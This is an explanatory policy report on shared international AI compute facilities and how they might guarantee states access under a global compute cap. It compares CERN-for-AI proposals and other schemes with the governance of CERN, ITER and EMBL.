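# Pooled International Compute Facilities as a Guarantee of AI Access Under a Global Cap

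## What is a pooled compute facility, and why would a global cap create demand for one?

A pooled compute facility is one or more data centres that several states govern jointly and whose capacity they share. Compute here means the computing power used to train or run AI systems, and the specialised chips that supply it. As of December 2026, no facility guarantees states a share of compute under a global cap, because no such cap exists.

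Some researchers who worry about very advanced AI want states to agree to cap the computing that goes into it. Most of that computing is in two countries, so a cap could leave nearly every other state with a small allowance or none. A shared facility is one way to offer those states something in return.

### Compute and how to count it

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that, of the three technical inputs to AI systems, compute is easier for governments to act on than data or algorithms. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to take back. Chips are physical objects, and large AI projects need thousands of them in buildings that draw a great deal of electricity. Outsiders can detect these buildings, owners can keep people out of them, and inspectors can count the chips inside. Only a handful of companies can make the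 chips.

Developers use compute for training and inference. Training creates or changes a model by running it over vast amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers. Inference is running a finished model to get answers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cost of training does not depend on how many people later use the model, while the cost of inference grows with every user. Ten countries can therefore share one trained model without paying for ten training runs, but they have to divide up the machines that run it.

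The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the speed of a machine is measured in FLOP per second. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), xAI's Colossus was the largest system in the world in March 2025, with 200,000 chips and a theoretical speed of about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At that speed, it would perform roughly 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, though real training runs fall well short of the theoretical speed.

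Chips differ a lot in power, so analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. The conversion is rough, and Pilz and colleagues warn that it is "not a standardized measurement". Chips work faster on less precise numbers, and the result depends on the precision the analyst picks. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the American systems had about 4.8 times the performance of the Chinese ones at 16-bit precision. The ratio was 7.7 in H100-equivalents, which they calculate from the lowest precision each chip supports. A treaty that used this unit would have to specify the formula first, and China and the United States would have reasons to disagree about it.

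The unit is also a poor guide to inference, which depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. *AI chips*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### What a cap could limit

"A cap on compute" can mean several things, and they would affect poorer states in different ways. The figures in these examples are invented.

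| Limit | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | The FLOP that may go into any one model | No developer may use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. |
| Stock cap | The chip capacity that may exist or operate | The world may operate no more than 20 million H100-equivalents. |
| National quota | The part of a stock cap that one state may hold or use | Of those 20 million, Kenya may operate 100,000. |

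A training cap applies to each model separately, so a company can still train many smaller models and serve as many users as it likes. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, includes such a cap, set far below the largest current runs. A stock cap is much less selective, since it restricts a hospital's inference along with a laboratory's training. National quotas only make sense under a stock cap, because it sets a total that can be divided among countries.

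No global cap of any type is in force. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but this is a unilateral rule that does not limit American holdings. In September 2026, an industry proposal to slow the development of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability available) failed. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that President Trump rejected it because he said America must stay ahead of China, and that the executive behind it conceded a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable. Even so, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) listed AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting because of concern about catastrophic risks.

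### Who holds the world's compute

Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), and around 18% in the rest of the world, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These are the newest country shares, dated 27 October 2026, and they are based largely on customs records.

The American share of new capacity appears to be higher still, at 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. The report also puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number, well above its 10% share of computing power, because China relies more on weaker chips. The report's figures call for some caution because it wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington. Still, the gap between China's two shares is a good reason not to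 set quotas by number of chips.

Many policy documents quote older shares of 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. These are shares of a sample of roughly 500 AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues identified from public sources up to early 2025, but Abecassis and colleagues present them as shares of global capacity.

The sample covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's systems and none of Apple's, and it probably covers governments better than companies, since governments publish more. It leaves out any system with less than 1% of the performance of the largest machine of its time, so a small university cluster in Nairobi or Dhaka would not appear. The figures for China are especially weak, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats them as lower bounds. Pilz and colleagues checked their country shares against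 other evidence and consider them robust, though they note that a single new system could shift the distribution noticeably.

The 2025 figure is a sum of known large clusters, while the 2026 figure is based on tracking chips across borders, so the fall in China's figure from 15% to 10% is not evidence of decline. Smuggling makes any count harder. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

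The broad picture holds despite these problems, and the shortage extends beyond poor countries. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) point out in *The Compute Coalition* that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than a single site in New Carlisle, Indiana. They found no major operational concentration of AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

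Saying that countries "hold" compute is also somewhat misleading. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. A data centre in one country may belong to a firm from a second and serve customers in a third. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) argues more generally that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its operations is enough to establish government control. Anyone drafting national quotas would have to decide which of these connections makes compute count towards a country's quota.

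### What a cap would do to states without chips

Suppose states froze the world's stock of AI chips and gave each country a quota equal to what it already had. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Based on Epoch AI's country shares, the United States would receive about 12.3 million and China 1.7 million. The other 190 or so states would share about 3.1 million. An equal split would give each about 16,000, less than a tenth of what Colossus had in March 2025. In practice, a few rich states would hold most of the 3.1 million, and many others would have almost nothing.

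A cap with quotas based on present holdings would roughly preserve today's distribution of computing power, but it would take away the option of catching up. A state without chips can now buy or rent some, or persuade a company to build on its territory. Supply is also growing. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The quotas would write into law a gap that now reflects differences in wealth and timing. The date of the freeze would also matter a great deal. With world capacity growing 3.3-fold a year, a country whose first large data centre opened twelve months too late could lose most of the quota it would otherwise have had.

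A training cap is easier on latecomers because it stops the leaders at a fixed point and lets others approach it as chips get cheaper. But this is little help to a state that could never reach the cap. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take about 12,000 H100s running at full theoretical speed, and realistically two or three times as many. At Colossus's cost per chip, even 12,000 would cost around $400 million. A state with a few hundred chips would be allowed to train such a model but would lack the hardware to do it. It would share in whatever safety the cap brought, which might be worth a great deal, but it would be no closer to having AI of its own.

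The states behind a cap have a practical reason to care about this. Sastry and colleagues list diversion, evasion and circumvention among the weaknesses of controls on compute. A government that gets nothing from a cap has little reason to turn away a company that wants to build outside it. A share in a pool would give that government something to lose. Large powers already use access to AI as a diplomatic offer. Hsiao reported that Xi Jinping used the summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies to propose a China-led open-source AI network for developing countries, on the same weekend that Trump rejected a slowdown.

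Some demand for shared compute would exist without any cap. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that a chip shortage and rising costs could price out researchers even in the United States, and it wants Congress to spend significantly more on the National AI Research Resource, a shared public programme. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and they doubt that any mid-sized economy could keep up alone.

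A training cap would stop the largest permitted run from growing, so the case for sharing its cost would weaken over time. A stock cap with national quotas would create another reason to pool, because a state could have enough money to buy chips but no right to operate them. By combining their quotas, twelve states with 16,000 H100-equivalents each could run a facility about the size of Colossus in 2025, which none of them could lawfully build alone.

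### What a pool could promise

A pool could offer its members a seat in its governance, time on its machines, or use of the models it produces. Proposals often use the word "access" for all three without distinguishing them, but a state can have any one of them without the others.

A seat gives a member a say in the budget, the rules and the choice of users, but it does not guarantee computing time. If a scientific committee awarded machine time purely on merit, a small member could vote at every meeting without its own researchers ever receiving any.

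Time on the machines lets a member's researchers run their own projects, such as training a model on local languages or medical records. This is most useful to countries that already have engineers and usable data. A country without them may leave its hours unused or give them to a foreign contractor.

Use of the models would reach many more people, since a ministry or clinic needs only a connection and some training. But inference capacity must grow with the number of users, and somebody else decides what the model can do. If members use the model remotely, it stays on the pool's machines and the operator can cut off a user's access. Anyone with enough chips can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, including states that never joined the pool.

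Each of these could be provided as a guarantee or as a discretionary grant, and the difference may not be apparent until something goes wrong. Under a discretionary grant, the owner decides each time whether to provide the service and can stop without breaking a promise. Ordinary commercial access to leading models is similar. Abecassis and colleagues observe that foreign providers of closed models can restrict, degrade or end their service, and they count "guaranteed AI access" among the benefits of a multinational partnership.

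For that phrase to mean much, the founding agreement would have to state the amount of compute promised or a formula for it, the conditions that a user must meet, the grounds on which the pool may suspend a member, who decides, and what the member can do if the pool fails to deliver. A fixed promise of 10,000 H100-equivalents would become a token share of the permitted total within a few years if that total kept growing at close to its present rate, while a promise of 1% of the total would grow with it.

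Even a well-drafted guarantee of access depends on who controls the facility. Enforcing a cap relies partly on the ability to keep people away from chips, and whoever runs the pool's machines could use that ability against a member.

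## What shared facilities have been proposed?

Researchers and think tanks have been proposing shared AI facilities for nearly a decade, mostly for reasons that have little to do with a cap. Some want Europe to catch up with American companies, some want more research on AI safety, and others want cheaper computing for developers in Africa and Latin America. Many proposals are called "CERN for AI", which makes them look more alike than they are.

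### The origin of "CERN for AI"

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which its member states fund and govern together. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call for a "CERN for AI" to one advocate, the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus argued that a collaboration on CERN's scale would share its results globally, include many scientists from different disciplines, and bring substantial funding to ambitious basic research. His aim was better science, and his proposal gave no country a claim to computing time.

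The survey distinguishes Marcus's call from two open letters in which European researchers asked for pan-European AI laboratories. One letter came from the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (now CAIRNE), which has since adopted the CERN label for its campaign.

By 2024, people used "CERN for AI" to mean several different institutions. One version would only provide computing for large research projects of any kind, as Sastry and colleagues point out. Another would train frontier models and try to do so safely. A third would work on public goods such as clean energy and medical research, and a fourth would work on a single public good, the science of understanding and controlling AI systems.

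The choice between a computing provider and a frontier laboratory matters a great deal to a state without chips. A provider would give the state's researchers time on the machines, while a laboratory would probably need most of the machines for its own training runs, and members would have to settle for the resulting models.

Sastry and colleagues describe several ways of sharing such models. The laboratory could keep a model on its own machines and let businesses in the participating countries use it remotely. It could send the trained parameters to a licensed company or agency in each country, which could then adapt the model to local needs. It might also publish the parameters once newer models had overtaken it. Sending out the parameters would make participating countries less dependent on the laboratory, but every licensed body would need security good enough to stop a determined thief,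 which Sastry and colleagues consider extremely difficult to achieve.

Sastry and colleagues also see a CERN for AI as a way for rivals to build trust. Countries would raise their investments step by step, each responding to the others. The more a country had put in, the less likely it would be to have a project of similar size hidden at home. This inference is weaker for the United States, which could make a very large contribution and still keep most of its chips. Sastry and colleagues are not confident about the idea as a whole. Such a body could be among the most radical expansions of international power in history, and they doubt that anyone has worked out how to govern it.

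### Access as a benefit, and as a reward

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, assign access and safety research to two different institutions.

Their Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced AI systems and distribute them to people whom commercial developers serve badly. A company's models may work poorly in local languages or cost too much, and the company may refuse the deeper access that local developers need to adapt them. Rather than build systems itself, the Collaborative could contract with existing AI companies, much as the vaccine fund Gavi buys from pharmaceutical companies, and spend the rest of its money on training and infrastructure in the countries it served.

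The AI Safety Project would look more like CERN. It would recruit top researchers to work out how to make advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse, and give them a large amount of compute, strong engineers and access to the leading companies' models. Member states would benefit from the research, but the Project would not provide services to users such as health ministries. The companies might not cooperate, since visiting researchers could copy their models. Ho and colleagues also worry that the Project would draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced systems, where they may be more useful.

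Ho and colleagues are also unsure that the Collaborative would do more for people's welfare than other development programmes with the same money. Lack of access is only one reason poor countries benefit little from AI. These countries also lack schools, infrastructure and local businesses that could put the technology to use, and fixing this would take substantial resources.

This is a serious objection to any pool presented as development aid. It is weaker under a cap, where governments would receive access partly in return for their cooperation, so providing it could be worthwhile even if clinics or roads would do more good per dollar.

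In what they call a more speculative proposal, Ho and colleagues similarly suggest that membership of the Collaborative could reward countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. They also suggest making access to computing resources conditional on joining a governance regime. The technology would have to be good enough to make joining worthwhile, but powerful general-purpose systems are also useful for attacks. The Collaborative might therefore have to exclude states that seemed likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, including some whose cooperation a cap would need.

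### A European laboratory

The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. Its first report, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), called for €30–35 billion over three years. The money would buy about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips. Juijn and colleagues thought this would make Europe competitive with the leading private companies by 2026.

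| Item | Estimated cost over three years |
|---|---|
| Superchips | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure | €6.5 billion |
| Links between chips | €5 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion |

The staff budget assumes 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year, far above normal public-sector pay. The energy figure seems too high, since the report's own assumptions about power use and electricity prices give about €0.9 billion, but this hardly affects the total. A bigger problem is that Juijn and colleagues estimated in 2024 what it would cost to match companies in 2026, and world capacity has been growing more than threefold a year. The total is therefore a poor guide to what the same ambition would cost now.

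The plan has one hub for researchers and one to five hubs for computing. Chips constantly exchange data during a large training run, so spreading them across every participating country would slow the work too much. If there were five computing hubs, each would hold 40,000 superchips, which by the plan's estimate is enough to train models on the scale that the leading companies were then developing. Most members would therefore host no hub. Members would also have no fixed share of computing time, because the laboratory's leaders would divide it among three to ten research programmes.

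*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) adds detail on legal form and membership. It favours a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body designed for research partnerships between governments and companies, with its legal basis in Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Such a body could take private money, develop commercial products and pay competitive salaries.

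A Joint Undertaking would also be quick to set up. EuroHPC, the one that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas a new treaty organisation like CERN would probably take years. But the EU's auditors found that EuroHPC had struggled to recruit and had only 36 staff, according to Petropoulos and colleagues.

The founding members would be the EU and other European Economic Area states, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would have votes, partly weighted by investment, and could use the more sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and receive only cloud products and a share in less sensitive research. Universities and companies from other countries could take part in particular programmes under strict security rules, and the laboratory could rent out spare capacity to private firms. Kenya, for example,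 would have no right to use the laboratory, although a Kenyan university might get some use out of it.

### What the EU has funded

The EU has not built this laboratory. At the time of the first report, the Commission had announced €800 million over three years for new AI infrastructure through EuroHPC, about 2.5% of what Juijn and colleagues wanted. EuroHPC's eight supercomputers then had a total of about 32,000 AI chips, most from older generations. Because the programme spread its money over many sites, no single machine could have more than about 5,000 of the new superchips.

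The commitments have grown a lot since then. Abecassis and colleagues put them at more than €20 billion in November 2025. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 AI chips, was already running, and France was due to get another, Alice Recoque, in 2026. The largest item was a set of five "gigafactories", each due to have more than 100,000 specialised chips by 2027. These were still plans at that date, and they depended on American chips.

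Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a "CERN of AI". The Commission has since described the gigafactories and a research programme called AI for Science as "akin to" one. In an article, Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, accuse the Commission of playing with words. *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from CESAER, an association of technical universities, reports that the article draws on a CAIRNE report of December 2025.

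Hoos and Irgens attribute CERN's success to six features:

- Governments founded it by treaty.
- It is independent of industry, of any single state and of the Commission, and it takes only public money.
- Each member appoints both a scientific and a political delegate to the governing body.
- Its funding is large and lasts for decades.
- Its people and machines are in one place.
- Scientists come from all over Europe for a time and take what they have learned back home.

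The gigafactories are separate supercomputers, and AI for Science is largely a set of grant calls that will run for a few years. Neither comes close to meeting the criteria on this list. But the Centre for Future Generations' plan would also fail some of them, because it relies on EU law instead of a new treaty and welcomes private investment. The two critics lead an organisation that has campaigned for a CERN for AI, so they have a stake in which projects use that name.

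For a state that mainly wants access, the terms of use matter more than the label. Several public supercomputers might give a research group in Estonia more machine time than one large laboratory with its own research agenda. The stronger part of Hoos and Irgens's argument is that a treaty can commit governments for decades, while a grant programme may be cut from the next budget.

### A partnership of "bridge powers"

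A memo by Abecassis and colleagues extends the idea beyond Europe. It proposes that "bridge powers" train frontier models together. These are countries with significant AI talent, data and computing that are too small to keep up with the frontier on their own. Hoos signed the memo, although it proposes a looser structure than the one he defends with Irgens.

The partnership would be "semi-distributed", with a few core facilities, fewer than one per member, and other data centres connected to them. Linked centres in different countries could share pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Individual centres could handle inference and fine-tune models for particular uses. Abecassis and colleagues concede that putting the chips in one place would work somewhat better.

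Members could contribute money, compute, data or staff, and their access and licensing rights would be "scaled accordingly". This is a sensible way to encourage rich countries to contribute, but a state with little to offer could expect little in return, as it could under quotas based on present holdings. The memo does leave room for some licences that all members would share.

The memo promises "guaranteed, cheap access" to the models, but it covers only training infrastructure and leaves most deployment decisions to the members. A country with a licence but no data centre would still have to find machines to run the model.

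It is unclear whether the bridge powers could reach the frontier. In the memo's chart, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. These figures cover only known clusters, and the gigafactories would improve Europe's position considerably if they open on time.

Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This evidence on talent is weaker than it looks, because the figure includes anyone who was born elsewhere and now works in California, and the partnership would have to persuade many of them to move. A related proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", borrows from the American-led satellite consortium and would put the United States at the centre.

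### Help for countries with almost no compute

The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) is much smaller, but it has run projects. *The International Computation and AI Network*, by Finland's centre for scientific computing (CSC), lists the founders as CSC, the Swiss foreign ministry, two Swiss technical universities, the Swiss supercomputing centre, a European network of AI researchers, and Data Science Africa. ETH Zurich (2024), one of the two universities, expected the network to be complete by 2025.

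The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) works as a broker. According to Swissinfo, the plan was to create an independent legal entity in Switzerland to match scientific projects with AI resources. Universities, companies, foundations and international organisations can contribute money, expertise or computing power, according to a statement made when LUMI, a supercomputer hosted in Finland, joined the network.

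The early projects dealt with weather prediction for African farmers, smartphone tools for spotting plant disease, and AI models for humanitarian work. Data Science Africa leads a project to help agriculture cope with climate change. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) also described a partnership with AI Singapore to adapt a Swiss language model for Southeast Asia.

A network like this can start quickly because it doesn't have to buy a data centre. But it guarantees very little access, since its partners are mostly research institutions and a country whose scientists propose no suitable project gets nothing. Angela Müller of the NGO AlgorithmWatch Switzerland told Swissinfo that the world needs alternatives to an AI economy dominated by a few huge companies, and that ICAIN should do more than look for further uses of AI.

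Other schemes give computing directly to African users. In February 2026, Italy's Cineca supercomputing centre and its partners announced 1.5 million GPU hours (hours on one AI chip) for 130 innovators across the continent, according to the AI Hub for Sustainable Development's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). Divided equally, this would give each innovator one chip for about 16 months. The grant equals roughly 170 chips running for a year, which is useful for adapting speech models to local languages but far too little to train a frontier model.

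The University of Cape Town is building a more permanent facility, a cluster that will be the largest of its kind at an African university and will serve researchers across Africa, according to the university's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026). The cluster is part of a £58 million British and Canadian aid programme that also funds other work. The proposed European laboratory would cost several hundred times as much as the whole programme.

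*Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, a draft from the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, proposes applying the Gavi model to computing. Gavi combines the vaccine orders of many poor countries. Manufacturers get a large and predictable market, and the countries get lower prices. Each country pays part of the cost, and its share rises as its economy grows. Gavi can also raise money early by issuing bonds that donor governments promise to repay over many years.

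ITS Rio proposes the same methods for compute, including "compute bonds", and adds regional hubs that would offer machines, training and technical help. Governments from rich and poor countries would share control with companies, research institutions and civil society. This design addresses the doubts of Ho and colleagues more directly than most, because it would fund training as well as access.

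The analogy with vaccines has limits. Gavi has bargaining power because it is a very large buyer, while a compute alliance would compete for chips with five American companies that own most of the world's supply. Chips also wear out or become obsolete, after four years on average according to Petropoulos and colleagues, so a government could still be repaying a ten-year compute bond long after the chips needed replacing. Gavi's approach might work better for buying computing time, or access to finished AI models, in bulk.

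### Shares in AI companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a different approach in 2025, which he calls open global investment. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Companies would continue to develop AGI under government regulation, but people, investment funds and governments worldwide would buy shares in them. A company might limit any one country to, say, 20% of its shares. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, and the company could place data centres in several countries to make seizure harder.

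Bostrom's argument is largely practical. He says that courts and investors already understand property rights, whereas an international project would take years to negotiate and would struggle to keep secrets if it hired from nearly 200 countries.

He also argues that shareholding would be less unequal than an American national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. A project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else would score about 0.96 worldwide, while he estimates that global share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92. That difference is small, and a pool that gave every state a meaningful share could be much more equal than either.

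Shares would also give their holders dividends and votes rather than computing. Bostrom accepts that the host government might restrict sales of advanced AI abroad for military reasons. A Kenyan pension fund could then profit from a model that Kenyan hospitals were not allowed to use. Under a stock cap, however, permitted computing would probably become more expensive, and shares in the companies that owned it would at least pass some of the gains to outsiders.

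### Who would benefit, and what a cap would change

| Proposal | What is pooled | Who may join | What members receive | Is a cap assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI, in Sastry and colleagues | Money for a large cluster | Ideally states from every region, including rivals | Machine time, models or research, depending on its aim | No |
| Frontier AI Collaborative, in Ho and colleagues | Public and private money, and technology from AI companies | A broad coalition, possibly only states that accept certain rules | AI systems, training and infrastructure | No, but access could reward states that accept limits |
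| AI Safety Project, in Ho and colleagues | Compute, researchers and access to models | Governments, companies and civil society groups concerned about risk, then others | Safety research | No |
| European laboratory, in Petropoulos and colleagues | Public and private money | European states and Canada, with a lower tier for others | Votes, models and research, depending on tier | No |
| Bridge-power partnership, in Abecassis and colleagues | Compute, money, talent and data | Mid-sized AI powers and research partners | Model licences and access, scaled to contributions | No |
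| ICAIN | Donated computing, money and expertise | Research institutes, companies, foundations and international bodies | Support for selected projects | No |
| Alliance for Compute Power, in ITS Rio | Purchasing power and donor money | Rich and poor countries, companies and civil society | Cheaper compute, regional hubs and training | No |
| Open global investment | Private and state capital | Anyone who can afford shares | Dividends and votes | No, but it could operate under one |

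The European laboratory and the bridge-power partnership would mainly serve rich middle powers, which can pay and want control over models they would otherwise have to buy from American or Chinese companies. The Collaborative, ICAIN and the compute alliance are more relevant to states with almost no computing of their own, as are the proposed United Nations AI fund and China's World AI Cooperation Organization. So far, these states have received small grants and pilot projects. None of the plans in the table gives them an enforceable right to time on a very large machine.

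The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) proposal assumes a limit, because a single consortium would develop the most advanced AI while governments prohibited such work elsewhere. Separately from their CERN for AI, Sastry and colleagues discuss a "compute reserve", in which a public body would buy some of the world's new chips and hold them back whenever AI seemed to be advancing too quickly. In one of their examples, customers would receive half of the chips they had ordered, and the reserve would keep the rest for at least six months. Meanwhile, it could let people use the stored chips for work that did not speed up AI development. The reserve would slow the growth of compute without setting a fixed ceiling, but it would give a shared facility a ready supply of chips.

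The other plans would need changes. The European laboratory and the bridge powers both want to compete at the frontier. A training cap below the largest current runs would remove much of that purpose, though the partners could reach the permitted maximum with a smaller budget. Under a stock cap, five gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would have to fit within Europe's quotas. A buying alliance could negotiate a lower price but could not buy more chips than its members were allowed to operate. ICAIN would need no quota of its own because it relies on machines that others already run, though their owners would probably have less spare capacity to give away.

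## What do CERN, ITER and EMBL show about running a shared facility?

Governments have run shared laboratories since the 1950s, and the founding agreements set out what members get for their money. A member of CERN helps choose the machines, and its scientists can apply to use them, but it has no fixed share of machine time. The same is true of ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France, and of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL). SESAME, a much smaller laboratory in Jordan, promises free access to its members' scientists. Its members look more like the states a cap would leave short of computing.

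### CERN: payment by income, access by merit

According to *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN* (Favre, 2017), CERN's founders wanted to restore Europe's position in science and get its states working together peacefully after the Second World War. The diplomacy took about five years. The documents in Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* start with a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie to a conference in Lausanne in 1949. UNESCO passed a resolution in 1950. Governments created a provisional council in 1952 and signed a convention in July 1953. The convention entered into force in September 1954.

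CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the organisation to "pure scientific and fundamental" research. CERN may not do military work, and it must publish its results or make them generally available. The publication rule reinforces the ban on military work, because a government has little reason to bring secret work to a laboratory that must make its results public.

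Each member pays a share of the construction and running costs that depends on its national income. The member states revise these shares every three years. If the members had a combined income of €10 trillion, for example, a country with an income of €100 billion would normally pay 1% of the budget. The members can reduce the share for a country with a low income per person and limit the share any one state pays. A state that joins late must also contribute to earlier construction costs.

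Members pay only for the programmes they take part in, but each must join at least one basic programme. A compute pool could easily copy this, so a state might pay for inference and take no part in training.

The Convention does not link machine time to payment. In practice, scientists propose experiments and committees of other scientists judge them, so a country that pays 1% of the budget might have researchers in 5% of the experiments, or in none. This benefits a poor country with excellent physicists, but a country with few physicists pays for a laboratory it hardly uses and has no claim to compensation.

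New members generally need the consent of every existing member. That rule is reasonable for a group of neighbouring countries, but it would be a serious flaw in a pool meant to get most of the world to accept a cap, because one hostile government could keep another country out.

### ITER: members build the parts

Seven parties signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006): China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European nuclear energy community. ITER's purpose is to show that nuclear fusion is a feasible source of energy for peaceful use.

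ITER's members can contribute finished components as well as money and staff, and each has a "Domestic Agency" that normally handles its contributions. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Europe covers 45.6% of the construction cost and the other six members cover 9.1% each, and members provide little of this in money. However, ITER's *2024 Financial Report* (2025) lists more cash than in-kind contributions for that year, €386 million compared with €216 million.

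Governments like to contribute in kind because they can spend the money at home, where their own companies learn to make the parts. But the parts come from factories on three continents and have to fit together, and one late or faulty component can delay the whole machine.

ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) attributes the project's delays to factory closures caused by the pandemic, unexpected difficulty in making some components, and overly optimistic planning. It also cites quality problems in design and manufacturing, and repairs to some key components.

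| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First plasma, a brief low-energy test | 2025 | Dropped |
| Start of research with a more complete machine | No equivalent | 2034 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for full fusion power | 2035 | 2039 |

The nine-year move from 2025 to 2034 overstates ITER's delay, because the 2025 test would have had little scientific value. The more important goals slipped by three or four years. But the 2016 plan was itself a revision. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that ITER was originally supposed to cost about $5 billion and begin testing in 2020, and that its budget had passed $22 billion by July 2024.

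The 2024 plan added about €5 billion, according to *ITER's new project baseline*, a page from the Polish plasma physics institute IFPiLM, which notes that contributions in kind make precise cost estimates difficult. In October 2025, the EU's auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, up €4.2 billion, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026). This exceeds BNN Bloomberg's figure for the whole project, so the two figures evidently cover different things. A pool that accepted chips, buildings and electricity as contributions would have the same trouble stating its total cost.

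ITER has done better since it changed the plan, though against a schedule it had only recently relaxed. It was slightly ahead of schedule and under cost in 2024 and 2025, according to ITER (2025). In July, World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that engineers had installed the sixth of the reactor chamber's nine sections almost six months early. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reported the seventh in November.

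The delays have also created a legal problem. The ITER Agreement took effect in October 2007 and lasts 35 years. It reserves up to the last five years for shutting down the reactor, so unless the members extend it, the shutdown could begin in 2037, two years before the main fusion experiments. They can add up to ten years, but they must agree unanimously by late 2036. A compute pool should not limit its members' access to a fixed term that construction delays could use up.

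The ITER Agreement has, however, been effective at keeping members in. No member could give notice to leave during the first ten years, and one that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction. Russia still had a role in ITER in September 2026 despite EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026), although CERN had ended its cooperation with Russia by then.

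ITER's ownership rules, set out in an annex in the Official Journal of the European Union (2006), are far more developed than CERN's. A member that makes an invention while working on ITER can own it, but must give the other members a free and irrevocable licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research. It must also offer them licences for commercial fusion, on terms at least as good as it gives anyone else. The ITER Organization owns what its staff invent and licenses it to all members equally. These licences continue even if a member withdraws, but a licensee that breaks the terms of a commercial licence can lose it.

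### EMBL: several sites and remote users

Ten states founded EMBL in 1974. According to *EMBL*, a page from Portugal's science funding agency, FCT, prominent scientists wanted an organisation like CERN for molecular biology, a field the United States then dominated. Many supporters of a European AI laboratory make the same argument today.

EMBL's *Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (2012), a reprint of the founding treaty, follows CERN's in most respects. Members pay according to national income, and the laboratory must publish its results. But EMBL must also concentrate on work "not normally or easily carried out in national institutions" and provide training and facilities for visiting scientists, so serving outsiders is part of its legal purpose.

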